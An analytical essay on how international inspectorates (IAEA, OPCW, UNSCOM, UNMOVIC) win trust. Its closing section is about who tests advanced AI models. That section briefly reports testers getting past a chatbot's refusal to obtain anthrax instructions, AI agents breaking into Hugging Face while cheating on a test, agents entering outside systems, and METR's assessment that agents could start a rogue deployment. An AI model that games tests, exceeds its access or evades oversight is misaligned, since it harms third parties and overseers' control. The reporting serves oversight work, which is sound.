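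Iran later raised the objection to intelligence as well. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explains that the agency, at the Board's request, assessed possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran "based on all information available". The assessment linked uranium traces at undeclared sites to an organised nuclear programme that had ended in the early 2000s. Iran suggested sabotage as a possible source of the traces and accused the agency of relying on documents forged by Israel. It did not claim that laboratories had misidentified the uranium. The Board found Iran in non-compliance less than two weeks later.

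### The power to name perpetrators in Syria

In April 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Syria. It could determine whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon but, as The Jerusalem Post notes, not who was responsible. From 2015 a joint OPCW-UN body could identify those responsible. It took up nine cases, listed in United Nations (2016), and blamed the Syrian government for three and Islamic State for one. After it also blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

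Britain and other governments then took the matter to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. At a special conference in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24, well over the required two-thirds, to have the OPCW's Secretariat identify the perpetrators. Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the Secretariat no such role, that a vote could not amend a treaty, and that only the Security Council could assign blame. The decision's supporters relied on the clause that makes the conference of members responsible for overseeing the convention and promoting its purpose. In November, members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that paid for the work.

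The resulting Investigation and Identification Team started in June 2019 with limited powers. According to its fifth report, OPCW (2026), it is not a court and cannot make final findings that a state has broken the convention. It can investigate only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or considers likely, and on which the earlier joint body did not report. The Secretariat still has no general power to investigate. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General told governments that only they could start an investigation.

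The team has issued five reports on seven attacks:

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
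| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

### How the team traced one cylinder

The Kafr Zeita report shows how much the Fact-Finding Mission had to do besides chemistry. On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder hit a hillside about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas it released injured 35 people whom the team could name and killed no one. The team received the cylinder six months later and concluded that someone had used it as a chlorine weapon (OPCW, 2022).

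The investigation team took 12 samples from the cylinder. Rust on its neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust on its body, which fits a stream of liquefied chlorine escaping from the top. Two designated laboratories tested the paint for a compound that forms on contact with reactive chlorine, and found 21 times as much near the neck. The broken brass valve had lost zinc from its surface, leaving red-brown copper. A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack shows this colour, which corrosion soon hides. The team therefore ruled out a cylinder left over from an earlier attack.

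To explain how the cylinder had arrived, a ballistics expert then calculated from the damage that it had struck the ground at about 120 metres per second. Without air resistance, an object has to fall about 735 metres to reach that speed (120² ÷ (2 × 9.8)). If pushed off the valley's edge, at most 30 metres up, the cylinder would have reached only about 24 metres per second. More than 40,000 computer simulations left a helicopter or a low, fast aeroplane as possible sources. The 20 witnesses who identified the type of aircraft all described a helicopter, and the terrain did not suit an aeroplane's approach.

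To find out whose helicopter it was, the team examined 13 airbases within range. It ruled out six held by opposition forces, which had no manned aircraft, and Aleppo's airport, which was unsuitable. Satellite images showed the right type of helicopter at only four of the remaining six. Witness statements and advice from former pilots pointed to Hama airbase, where the air force had assigned some helicopters to the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The team could not establish who had given the order in this case.

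The team found "reasonable grounds" for these conclusions, which is the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies and lower than a criminal court's. In March 2026, OPCW (2026) corrected the report to add that manufacturers make industrial gas cylinders for multiple uses. The correction did not change the conclusion, but it was a sensible warning against reading too much into the cylinders' markings.

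### The objections and the dissent over Douma

The Assad government denied every chemical attack and refused to admit the team. It argued in 2022 that using chemicals in an open valley such as the one at Kafr Zeita would have been militarily futile. Russia and Syria also said that the government's opponents had staged attacks and supplied the samples and witnesses that inspectors relied on.

The criticism of sources has some basis. In *SNHR Welcomes the Outcome of the Fifth Report by the OPCW* (2026), the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documented the Assad government's abuses, describes itself as a primary source for all the team's reports. The team answers that no single source decides a case. It pays nobody for help, checks the location and metadata of videos, and sends laboratories control samples along with the real ones. None of the nine outside specialists it used for Kafr Zeita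 had worked on the incident before. These precautions cannot establish what happened to an object before the OPCW received it. The government that complained about remote investigation was also refusing entry.

A more awkward challenge came from inside the OPCW. After an attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets before inspectors had reached the site. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attack had involved a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, had argued in an assessment that leaked that May that the two cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained that managers had altered a draft report and left out doubts about whether chlorine explained the deaths. Henderson repeated his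 case at an informal meeting of Security Council members that Russia called in January 2020.

The OPCW answered the following month with the results of an inquiry into the leak. It said Henderson had not belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission and had only a supporting role, and that Whelan had left the organisation before the mission did most of its analysis. The director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the conclusions. Much of this concerned the two men's standing, which could not settle whether a falling cylinder had made the hole in a particular roof. The investigation team addressed that question in its 2023 report, using new analyses by outside experts. It concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people it could name. The report is a much better reply than the inquiry, although the OPCW chose the experts and so was still reviewing its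 own work.

Most governments accepted the team's work, but fewer would support penalties. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. In January 2026 the European Union expressed "full confidence" in the team's impartiality and said it was ready to consider further sanctions, according to *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

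### What changed after Assad fell

A member of the investigation team entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, two months after Assad fled. That September the new government gave the team documents, the first cooperation it had received from Damascus. Security and logistics still kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its report, and its experts expected little useful evidence to remain there after nine years.

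The OPCW and the Syrian authorities made larger discoveries in May 2026, when they found a cache of chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). According to the Syrian state news agency SANA, Syria's mission to the OPCW said the finds included 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta, near Damascus, in 2013. The mission also announced 18 arrests.

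If these comparisons are correct, they strongly support the team's first report, because they would mean the government it blamed had the type of bomb it described. But Syria's new leaders fought Assad and have their own reasons to confirm his guilt. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the OPCW independently confirmed the discovery of undeclared munitions, while the detailed inventory came from the Syrian side.

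In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014. Defence24 adds that the bombs were empty and that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remained open. In November the OPCW's director-general told member states that inspectors had found more suspected production equipment early that month. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that a Syrian minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of records. Such records could help establish who gave the order at Kafr Zeita, which the team failed to do.

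### Testing the distinction

The nuclear case fits the distinction between measurement, inference and attribution fairly well. Swipe sampling entered routine use with little resistance, while the evaluation of whole states caused years of argument. The Secretariat introduced both under existing agreements, so the usual explanation for such resistance, that inspectors enlarge their powers without asking, cannot account for the difference. Attribution rarely arises as a separate question in safeguards, because a state is responsible for the nuclear material on its territory, though Iran tried to raise it by suggesting sabotage.

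The Syrian case broadly supports the distinction. Russia tolerated the joint body, which could name perpetrators, for less time than it tolerated a mission that could not, and it fought hardest against giving that power to the OPCW. Critics of the samples mainly questioned who had collected them and what the results meant. They seldom claimed that a designated laboratory had misidentified a chemical.

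Douma fits less neatly, because the Fact-Finding Mission's report named nobody yet caused at least as much anger as any that did. Readers could make the attribution themselves. The opposition had no aircraft, so if the cylinders fell from the sky, the government or its allies had dropped them. If people had placed them by hand, suspicion would fall on the opposition. Marea is the reverse case, since the team named Islamic State as the perpetrator, but the group had no seat at the OPCW and no government to defend it.

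Uncertainty accounts for part of the pattern. If a measurement is 99% reliable, and the inference and the attribution that depend on it are each 90% reliable, the whole chain is about 80% reliable. A government can therefore accept the chemistry and, in good faith, doubt the finding about who was responsible. But uncertainty cannot explain why Douma provoked more protest than Marea, where the team also had to infer who was responsible. The difference was that the conclusion about Douma damaged a government with allies. An inspectorate will avoid some disputes by not naming anyone, but not when its evidence leaves only one suspect.

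## Impartiality and other reasons for trusting inspectors

A host state may accept inspectors' chemical analysis but still suspect that they work for a rival government. Inspectors are *impartial* if they do not put any one state's interests above the others'. The UN inspections in Iraq are an unusually good test of how much impartiality matters, because two commissions with nearly the same legal rights worked there one after the other. Governments lent the first commission most of its experts, while the second employed its own.

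### A commission of borrowed experts

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. In an exchange of letters that May, Iraq agreed to unannounced inspections of declared and undeclared sites. Inspectors could also copy records, interview staff, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad.

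UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) explains that no international inspectorate for these weapons existed in 1991. UNSCOM therefore recruited inspectors from national defence laboratories and from governments' advisers at the disarmament talks in Geneva. The inspectors' governments kept paying their salaries, and UNSCOM covered travel and daily expenses. Governments also lent aircraft, secure radios and laboratories, and two shared satellite and aerial images case by case.

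UNSCOM was short of money, which made this help hard to refuse. The Council had decided that Iraq should pay for the inspections, but until 1996 Iraq would not sell oil on the UN's terms, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 its chairman, Rolf Ekeus, warned that it might have to start closing down in January. Borrowing help was also quick. UNSCOM sent out its first inspection team in June 1991, two months after the Council created it.

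By March 1998, according to UNSCOM (1998), the borrowed experts had supervised the destruction of 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 48 long-range missiles. They had also exposed a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995.

The inspectors' hardest task was to check destruction that no outsider had watched. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept some weapons, including 85 operational missiles, and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Inspectors tried to compile a *material balance*, which compares what a country imported or made with what it has used, destroyed or still holds. For missile engines made in Iraq, they compared the estimated weight of the missing parts with the weight of the melted metal that Iraq showed them.

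A panel that reviewed this work for the Security Council reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles (Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). But Iraq had not proved what happened to 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent or to about 500 bombs, and the chemical balance relied on Iraqi figures that UNSCOM had not fully verified.

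### Two eavesdropping operations

Iraqi security units hid weapons and documents from inspectors, so UNSCOM began listening to the units' radios. Time reports that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. British specialists deciphered the recordings. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's managers thought the eavesdropping was becoming too dangerous, and according to Ritter, the United States took it over in March 1998.

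The United States then passed on what it considered relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that this intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes on Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration replied that UN resolutions explicitly called for intelligence support, and that Iraq was to blame for having the same units guard both its weapons and its regime.

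Two months later, Gellman (1999) revealed a second operation, which UNSCOM had neither authorised nor benefited from. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the interception had nothing to do with banned weapons. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, all denied knowing about the operation.

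In the first operation, UNSCOM had a legitimate purpose but no control over what the United States kept. In the second, the inspectors did not know what their equipment was doing, so even fair-minded ones could not have protected Iraq. An inspectorate that depends on lent equipment can therefore serve one state's interests even if all its staff are impartial.

### What the revelations damaged

UNSCOM had lost its access before the revelations, so they did not cause the loss. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return. Iraq had accused them of spying well before the press reports, so suspicion may have contributed to the bans. But Iraq also had weapons programmes to hide when it first obstructed the inspectors.

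The reports of U.S. spying reduced UNSCOM's chances of returning. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found officials worried that the uproar could also harm other UN disarmament work. Russia and China wanted Butler to resign, while the United States and Britain backed him, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Butler left in June 1999. Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, attributes UNSCOM's apparent end to Iraq's refusal and to the widening split in the Security Council.

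The scandal did much less harm to the credibility of UNSCOM's findings. The review panel, which included a Russian and a Chinese diplomat, met after the first spying reports and still concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes. By Springer's count, 14 of the panel's 20 members came from those two bodies, so it was hardly independent. Its conclusion also suited Russia, France and China, which wanted the Council to lift its sanctions and rely on monitoring, while the United States and Britain wanted sanctions to stay until Iraq had disarmed fully. These governments disagreed more about how to respond to the inspectors' findings than about the findings themselves.

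### A commission with its own staff

The panel recommended that inspectors have "a clear United Nations identity", that the UN employ them directly wherever possible, and that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (United Nations, 1999) reports that eleven members voted for the resolution and four abstained. China, France and Russia were among those abstaining.

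UNMOVIC's organisational plan followed most of the panel's advice. It made most staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government, and allowed experts on government salaries only in special circumstances (United Nations (2000)). Only the chairman and one office received intelligence. Staff could still talk to the governments that supplied it, to clarify a report or indicate what would be useful. These conversations were probably unavoidable, but they could give those governments a little information, because a question can reveal what inspectors already know.

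The new rules also deprived the inspectors of experienced colleagues. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for jobs at UNMOVIC. The Arms Control Association reported worries that the new body would be worse at spotting inconsistencies in Iraq's declarations. According to the Washington Institute, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, was resisting pressure from Council members who wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control specialists out. Without them, UNMOVIC would have looked more neutral to Iraq but been less able to catch it cheating.

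Iraq rejected UNMOVIC anyway and kept it out for almost three years. It agreed to inspections in September 2002, when the United States was threatening war, and they began that November after a unanimous Council resolution. The staffing rules had been in place since 2000, so they cannot explain why Iraq changed its mind in 2002. They may have made it easier for Russia, China and France to support the resolution.

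### The findings of early 2003

Blix had to report on weapons that Iraq might have destroyed without keeping proof. UNMOVIC grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters. In January 2003, Blix told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February, he warned it not to assume that weapons existed just because inspectors could not account for them. UNMOVIC also found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 km, and Iraq destroyed more than 60 of these missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision.

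On 7 March Blix said the remaining work would take months. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

The American and British governments decided not to wait, arguing that Iraq had not given the full cooperation the Council demanded and that more inspections would not disarm it. On 16 March the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had a record of underestimating Iraq. The inspectors left two days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

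After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with a freedom that no inspectorate had enjoyed. Its main report, in 2004, allows a comparison:

| Subject | UN inspectors, early 2003 | US government, early 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | No evidence of a revival | Iraq had revived it | Iraq ended it in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
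| Chemical weapons | Large amounts unaccounted for, which might or might not exist | A stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of agent | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, and only old, abandoned munitions remained |
| Mobile biological weapons plants | No evidence found | At least seven | No evidence found |
| Missiles | Al Samoud 2 exceeded the range limit | Iraq was breaking the limit | Iraq had built missiles that broke the limit |

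The Iraq Survey Group's conclusions are especially believable because they embarrassed the government that had sent it. Charles Duelfer, who led the group when it reported, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman.

The inspectors' findings were much closer to the truth than the American claims, partly because the inspectors claimed less. They never said that Iraq had disarmed, and Blix later wrote that he too had suspected it of hiding weapons. A government could read his reports and still reasonably fear a hidden stockpile. Fear of a nuclear program was harder to justify, because the IAEA had given a clear answer on that question.

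Cheney questioned the IAEA's competence. The agency had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and he used that failure to dismiss a later finding that turned out to be right. France, Germany and Russia wanted to give the inspectors more time, but these governments also opposed the war, so their position does not show how much UNMOVIC's impartial staffing increased their trust.

### A survey of 121 countries

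Liese and colleagues studied what makes officials defer to international bodies. They received 362 questionnaires from officials working on agriculture or finance, mostly heads of ministry units. The officials rated, on a seven-point scale, how far their unit had considered a body's advice because they saw the body as an expert whose advice needed no further examination. This produced 1,785 ratings of nine bodies, including the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD.

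The officials also rated the possible reasons for deference. *Impartiality* meant that a body did not represent some countries' interests more than others', *objectivity* meant that it did not favour particular values or ideologies, and *impact* meant that it helped to address global challenges effectively.

The main results are standardised regression coefficients, which make ratings on different scales comparable. For example, a coefficient of 0.5 for impact means that officials who rated a body one standard deviation higher on impact tended to rate its expert authority half a standard deviation higher. The second column adjusts for the body's power to coerce, pressure from others and whether its advice already matched national policy.

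| Perceived quality | Main model | With the additional controls |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.534 | 0.360 |
| Objectivity | 0.115 | 0.144 |
| Impartiality | Slightly negative, not significant | Slightly negative, not significant |

Impartiality still had no significant effect when Liese and colleagues left the impact rating out of the analysis. They did this to test whether the rating was absorbing the effect of impartiality, which could happen if officials think impartial bodies are more effective. They also expected officials to care more about impartiality when the advice went against national policy, but found no sign of this. Objectivity mattered only for some groups. For example, it was associated with expert authority for organisations with little power to coerce, but not for those with more.

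Even within its own field, the survey's results could be biased, because the same official rated both a body's qualities and its authority. A generally good opinion of the body could raise both ratings. Liese and colleagues found no sign of this in a statistical test, but acknowledge the test's limitations. The survey was also taken at one time, so it cannot rule out that officials believe in a body's impact because they already rely on it.

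The results are harder to apply to inspectors. An official who suspects that the IMF's advice on public debt favours creditor countries can ignore the parts that seem biased. Considering the advice takes little effort and reveals almost nothing to the IMF. A government that admits a biased inspector cannot protect itself by ignoring parts of the report, because the inspector may have passed on the location of its air defences before the government reads it.

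The officials also answered as recipients of advice, whereas a host is the subject of an inspection. They are more like other governments, which receive inspectors' findings and decide what to do about them. The survey suggests that these governments would care most about whether the inspectors had been effective. Consistent with this, the review panel relied on UNSCOM's record after the spying reports, and Cheney cited the IAEA's earlier failure. But a report on fertiliser policy does not accuse anyone, and impartiality may matter more to governments when inspectors accuse an ally.

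### When a body with its own interests can persuade

A government may have to decide whether to believe an international body that does not share its interests. Fang and Stone, in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, model this decision as a game. There is a crisis with probability one half. The body has some private information and reports to the government. The government can then choose a policy itself or hand the decision to a domestic expert, who is better informed than the body. Changing policy is a burden to the government but not to the body or the expert.

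Suppose that the body is right 80% of the time and the expert 90%, that a wrong policy costs the government 100, and that changing policy costs it another 50. These numbers are invented, but they follow the model's rules. If the government believes the body's report, its expected costs are:

| The body reports | Keep the old policy | Change policy at once | Let the expert decide |
|---|---|---|---|
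| No crisis | 20 | 130 | 23 |
| Crisis | 80 | 70 | 47 |

The government would therefore keep its policy after a reassuring report and call in the expert after an alarm. But the body ignores the cost of change, so it always prefers the expert, who is wrong 10% of the time. An unchanged policy is wrong 20% of the time even when the body sees no crisis. The body would raise the alarm whatever it had seen, and the government ignores the report because it knows this.

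Now suppose there is an even chance that the expert is an activist who will change policy regardless of the facts. If the body sees no crisis, a false alarm would lead to the wrong policy 45% of the time, compared with 20% if it told the truth. The body now has a reason to be honest, so the government can believe its alarms. With these numbers, the government would still let the expert decide after an alarm, with an expected loss of 58.5.

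According to Fang and Stone, a body can influence a government in this way only under certain conditions:

- the cost of changing policy is neither so low that the government would call in the expert anyway nor so high that it never would;
- domestic experts are likely to favour change whatever the facts;
- the body is more moderate than those experts, so a false alarm could bring about a policy it does not want.

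In the model, the body has no reason to be honest if the experts may instead favour the existing policy. Such experts would keep that policy, so the body would lose nothing by raising a false alarm.

Fang and Stone illustrate the model with the SARS epidemic of 2003. China's leaders distrusted the WHO, but in April they replaced the health minister and began to cooperate. In Fang and Stone's reading, the WHO's warning was credible because it strengthened Chinese health experts who might push for radical openness, and because the WHO would have damaged its own standing if the outbreak had proved minor. But the WHO's alerts had also sharply reduced travel to China, and a Chinese doctor had publicly challenged the official figures. Economic pressure and evidence from inside the country could explain the change in policy equally well.

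The model helps explain when governments trust an inspectorate's findings, but not why a host admits inspectors, since a host that is cheating already knows the facts. In early 2003 Blix knew that officials in Washington who already favoured war would use any accusation he made. If he wanted to avoid a war, he had good reason not to accuse Iraq wrongly, so a government could put more trust in an accusation from him. The same motive can make an inspector's reassurances less credible, since a government that favoured war could suspect Blix of playing down what he found. This application goes beyond Fang and Stone's own examples.

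### Where the evidence conflicts

The evidence from Iraq and the survey both mostly indicate that inspectors' reputation for effectiveness matters more than their impartiality to whether their findings are accepted. Governments used UNSCOM's results after its links to American intelligence had become public, and Washington did not accept UNMOVIC's results despite its more independent staffing. Fang and Stone explain why differing interests need not prevent belief, but their explanation depends on demanding conditions, and they illustrate it without testing it.

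The evidence conflicts mainly on access and political support. Liese and colleagues found no effect of impartiality, yet the spying reports helped to end UNSCOM and led the Council to rewrite the rules for its successor. This could be because a government risks more by admitting an inspector than by reading advice. However, Russia, China and France already disagreed with the United States over sanctions, and may have used the scandal to support a position they would have taken anyway. The most direct way to find out would be to put the survey's questions to officials whose own plants are under inspection, but nobody has done this.

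Iraq's experience suggests that specific controls on information are a better basis for trust than a general reputation for fairness. Iraq's secrets would have been safer if UNSCOM had used its own equipment and required any government that helped intercept Iraqi messages to hand over or destroy everything it recorded. Paying inspectors through the UN removes one way for secrets to reach a rival, but others remain. Iran, for example, fears that data in the IAEA's official reports could guide attacks, and it would have that fear even if every inspector were impartial.

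## Who tests advanced AI systems today, and by what right

The companies that build the most capable AI models still do much of the safety testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes. A few outside bodies also have a role, and all but one of them depend on the developers' consent:

| Body | Source of authority | What it may see | Who can end its access | What follows from its findings |
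|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Voluntary agreements | Models before release | The developer, and in practice the US government | Developers may fix weaknesses, and British agencies may issue warnings |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Voluntary agreements | Models before and after release | The developer | Advice to developers and American agencies |
| METR, reviewing several companies | An agreement with each company | Internal models and private information | The company | A public report |
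| METR, inside Anthropic | An agreement with Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic | A public report that Anthropic cannot veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements with OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI | Mostly public reports, with redactions |
| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Documents, models and source code | Nobody, unless a court intervenes | Orders to fix or withdraw a model, and fines |
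| Auditors under the White House accord | A voluntary accord | Whatever the company agrees to | The company | No set penalty |

Only the European Commission resembles the IAEA or the OPCW, because it acts for 27 states and checks whether companies follow a rule those states agreed on. Most other testers look for dangers rather than check compliance. If they find that a model can break into a computer network, there is usually no rule for what the developer must do about it.

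### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* announced the present name, which Kyle thought was closer to what most people would expect of the institute. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts there tricking a chatbot into sharing instructions for making anthrax, turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

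AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and giving it that power would require legislation, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It does not set rules either. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says the institute wants to contribute expertise to technical standards, not to mandate requirements for developers.

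Testers don't need permission to examine an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. AISI tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer's refusal to allow testing therefore matters most for the newest closed models.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In its October 2026 post, AISI names a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is apparently the same body under a newer name.

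CAISI has also tested Chinese open-weight models without asking their makers. In September 2025 it reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The US commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese reader could reasonably doubt CAISI's impartiality, because the secretary who oversees it also promotes competing American products.

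### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched an important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. The press had not yet reported any general policy of this kind. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

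On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety.

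The press described a request, not a legal order. But as enikos.gr points out, the companies had to choose between disappointing a British tester and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had good reason to take the request seriously, because the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Mint reports that Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined to comment.

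A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy unless American authorities had tested the model first. According to The Indian Express, British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says that neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the two press reports.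 Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 forty days before the reversal.

Narayan confirmed in a speech the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. According to NDTV Profit, he gave credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had spoken to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

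Unlike the IAEA in its dispute with North Korea, Britain had no formal body to report the refusal to, so it lobbied. The US government gave no public reason for reversing its decision, so it is impossible to say whether respect for AISI's work helped. That work evidently had not prevented the institute from losing access.

### Evaluators without a government

Several non-profit groups test models under agreements with the developers. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In February and March 2026 it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it monitored them.

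METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have made one highly resistant to detection and shutdown, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have left the pilot without the public knowing. METR also admits that it resisted redactions less strongly in some cases because it needed good working relationships. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. These disclosures help readers judge the report,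 though they still cannot know what a less dependent evaluator would have published.

METR and another group, Redwood Research, also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR later began investigating incidents where Anthropic's models had entered outside organisations' systems.

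Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this to argue that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an outsider who sees only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. The argument is persuasive, though Apollo had an interest in making it because it hoped to become one of these evaluators.

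### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. By December, Anthropic had largely given one outside team that access.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They are not allowed to see customer data, privileged legal communications or, generally, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR keeps the team separate even from its own researchers who work on other projects with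 Anthropic.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive. Other evaluators have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

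Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic could presumably end METR's access if it accepted the bad publicity, a choice banks don't have with their examiners.

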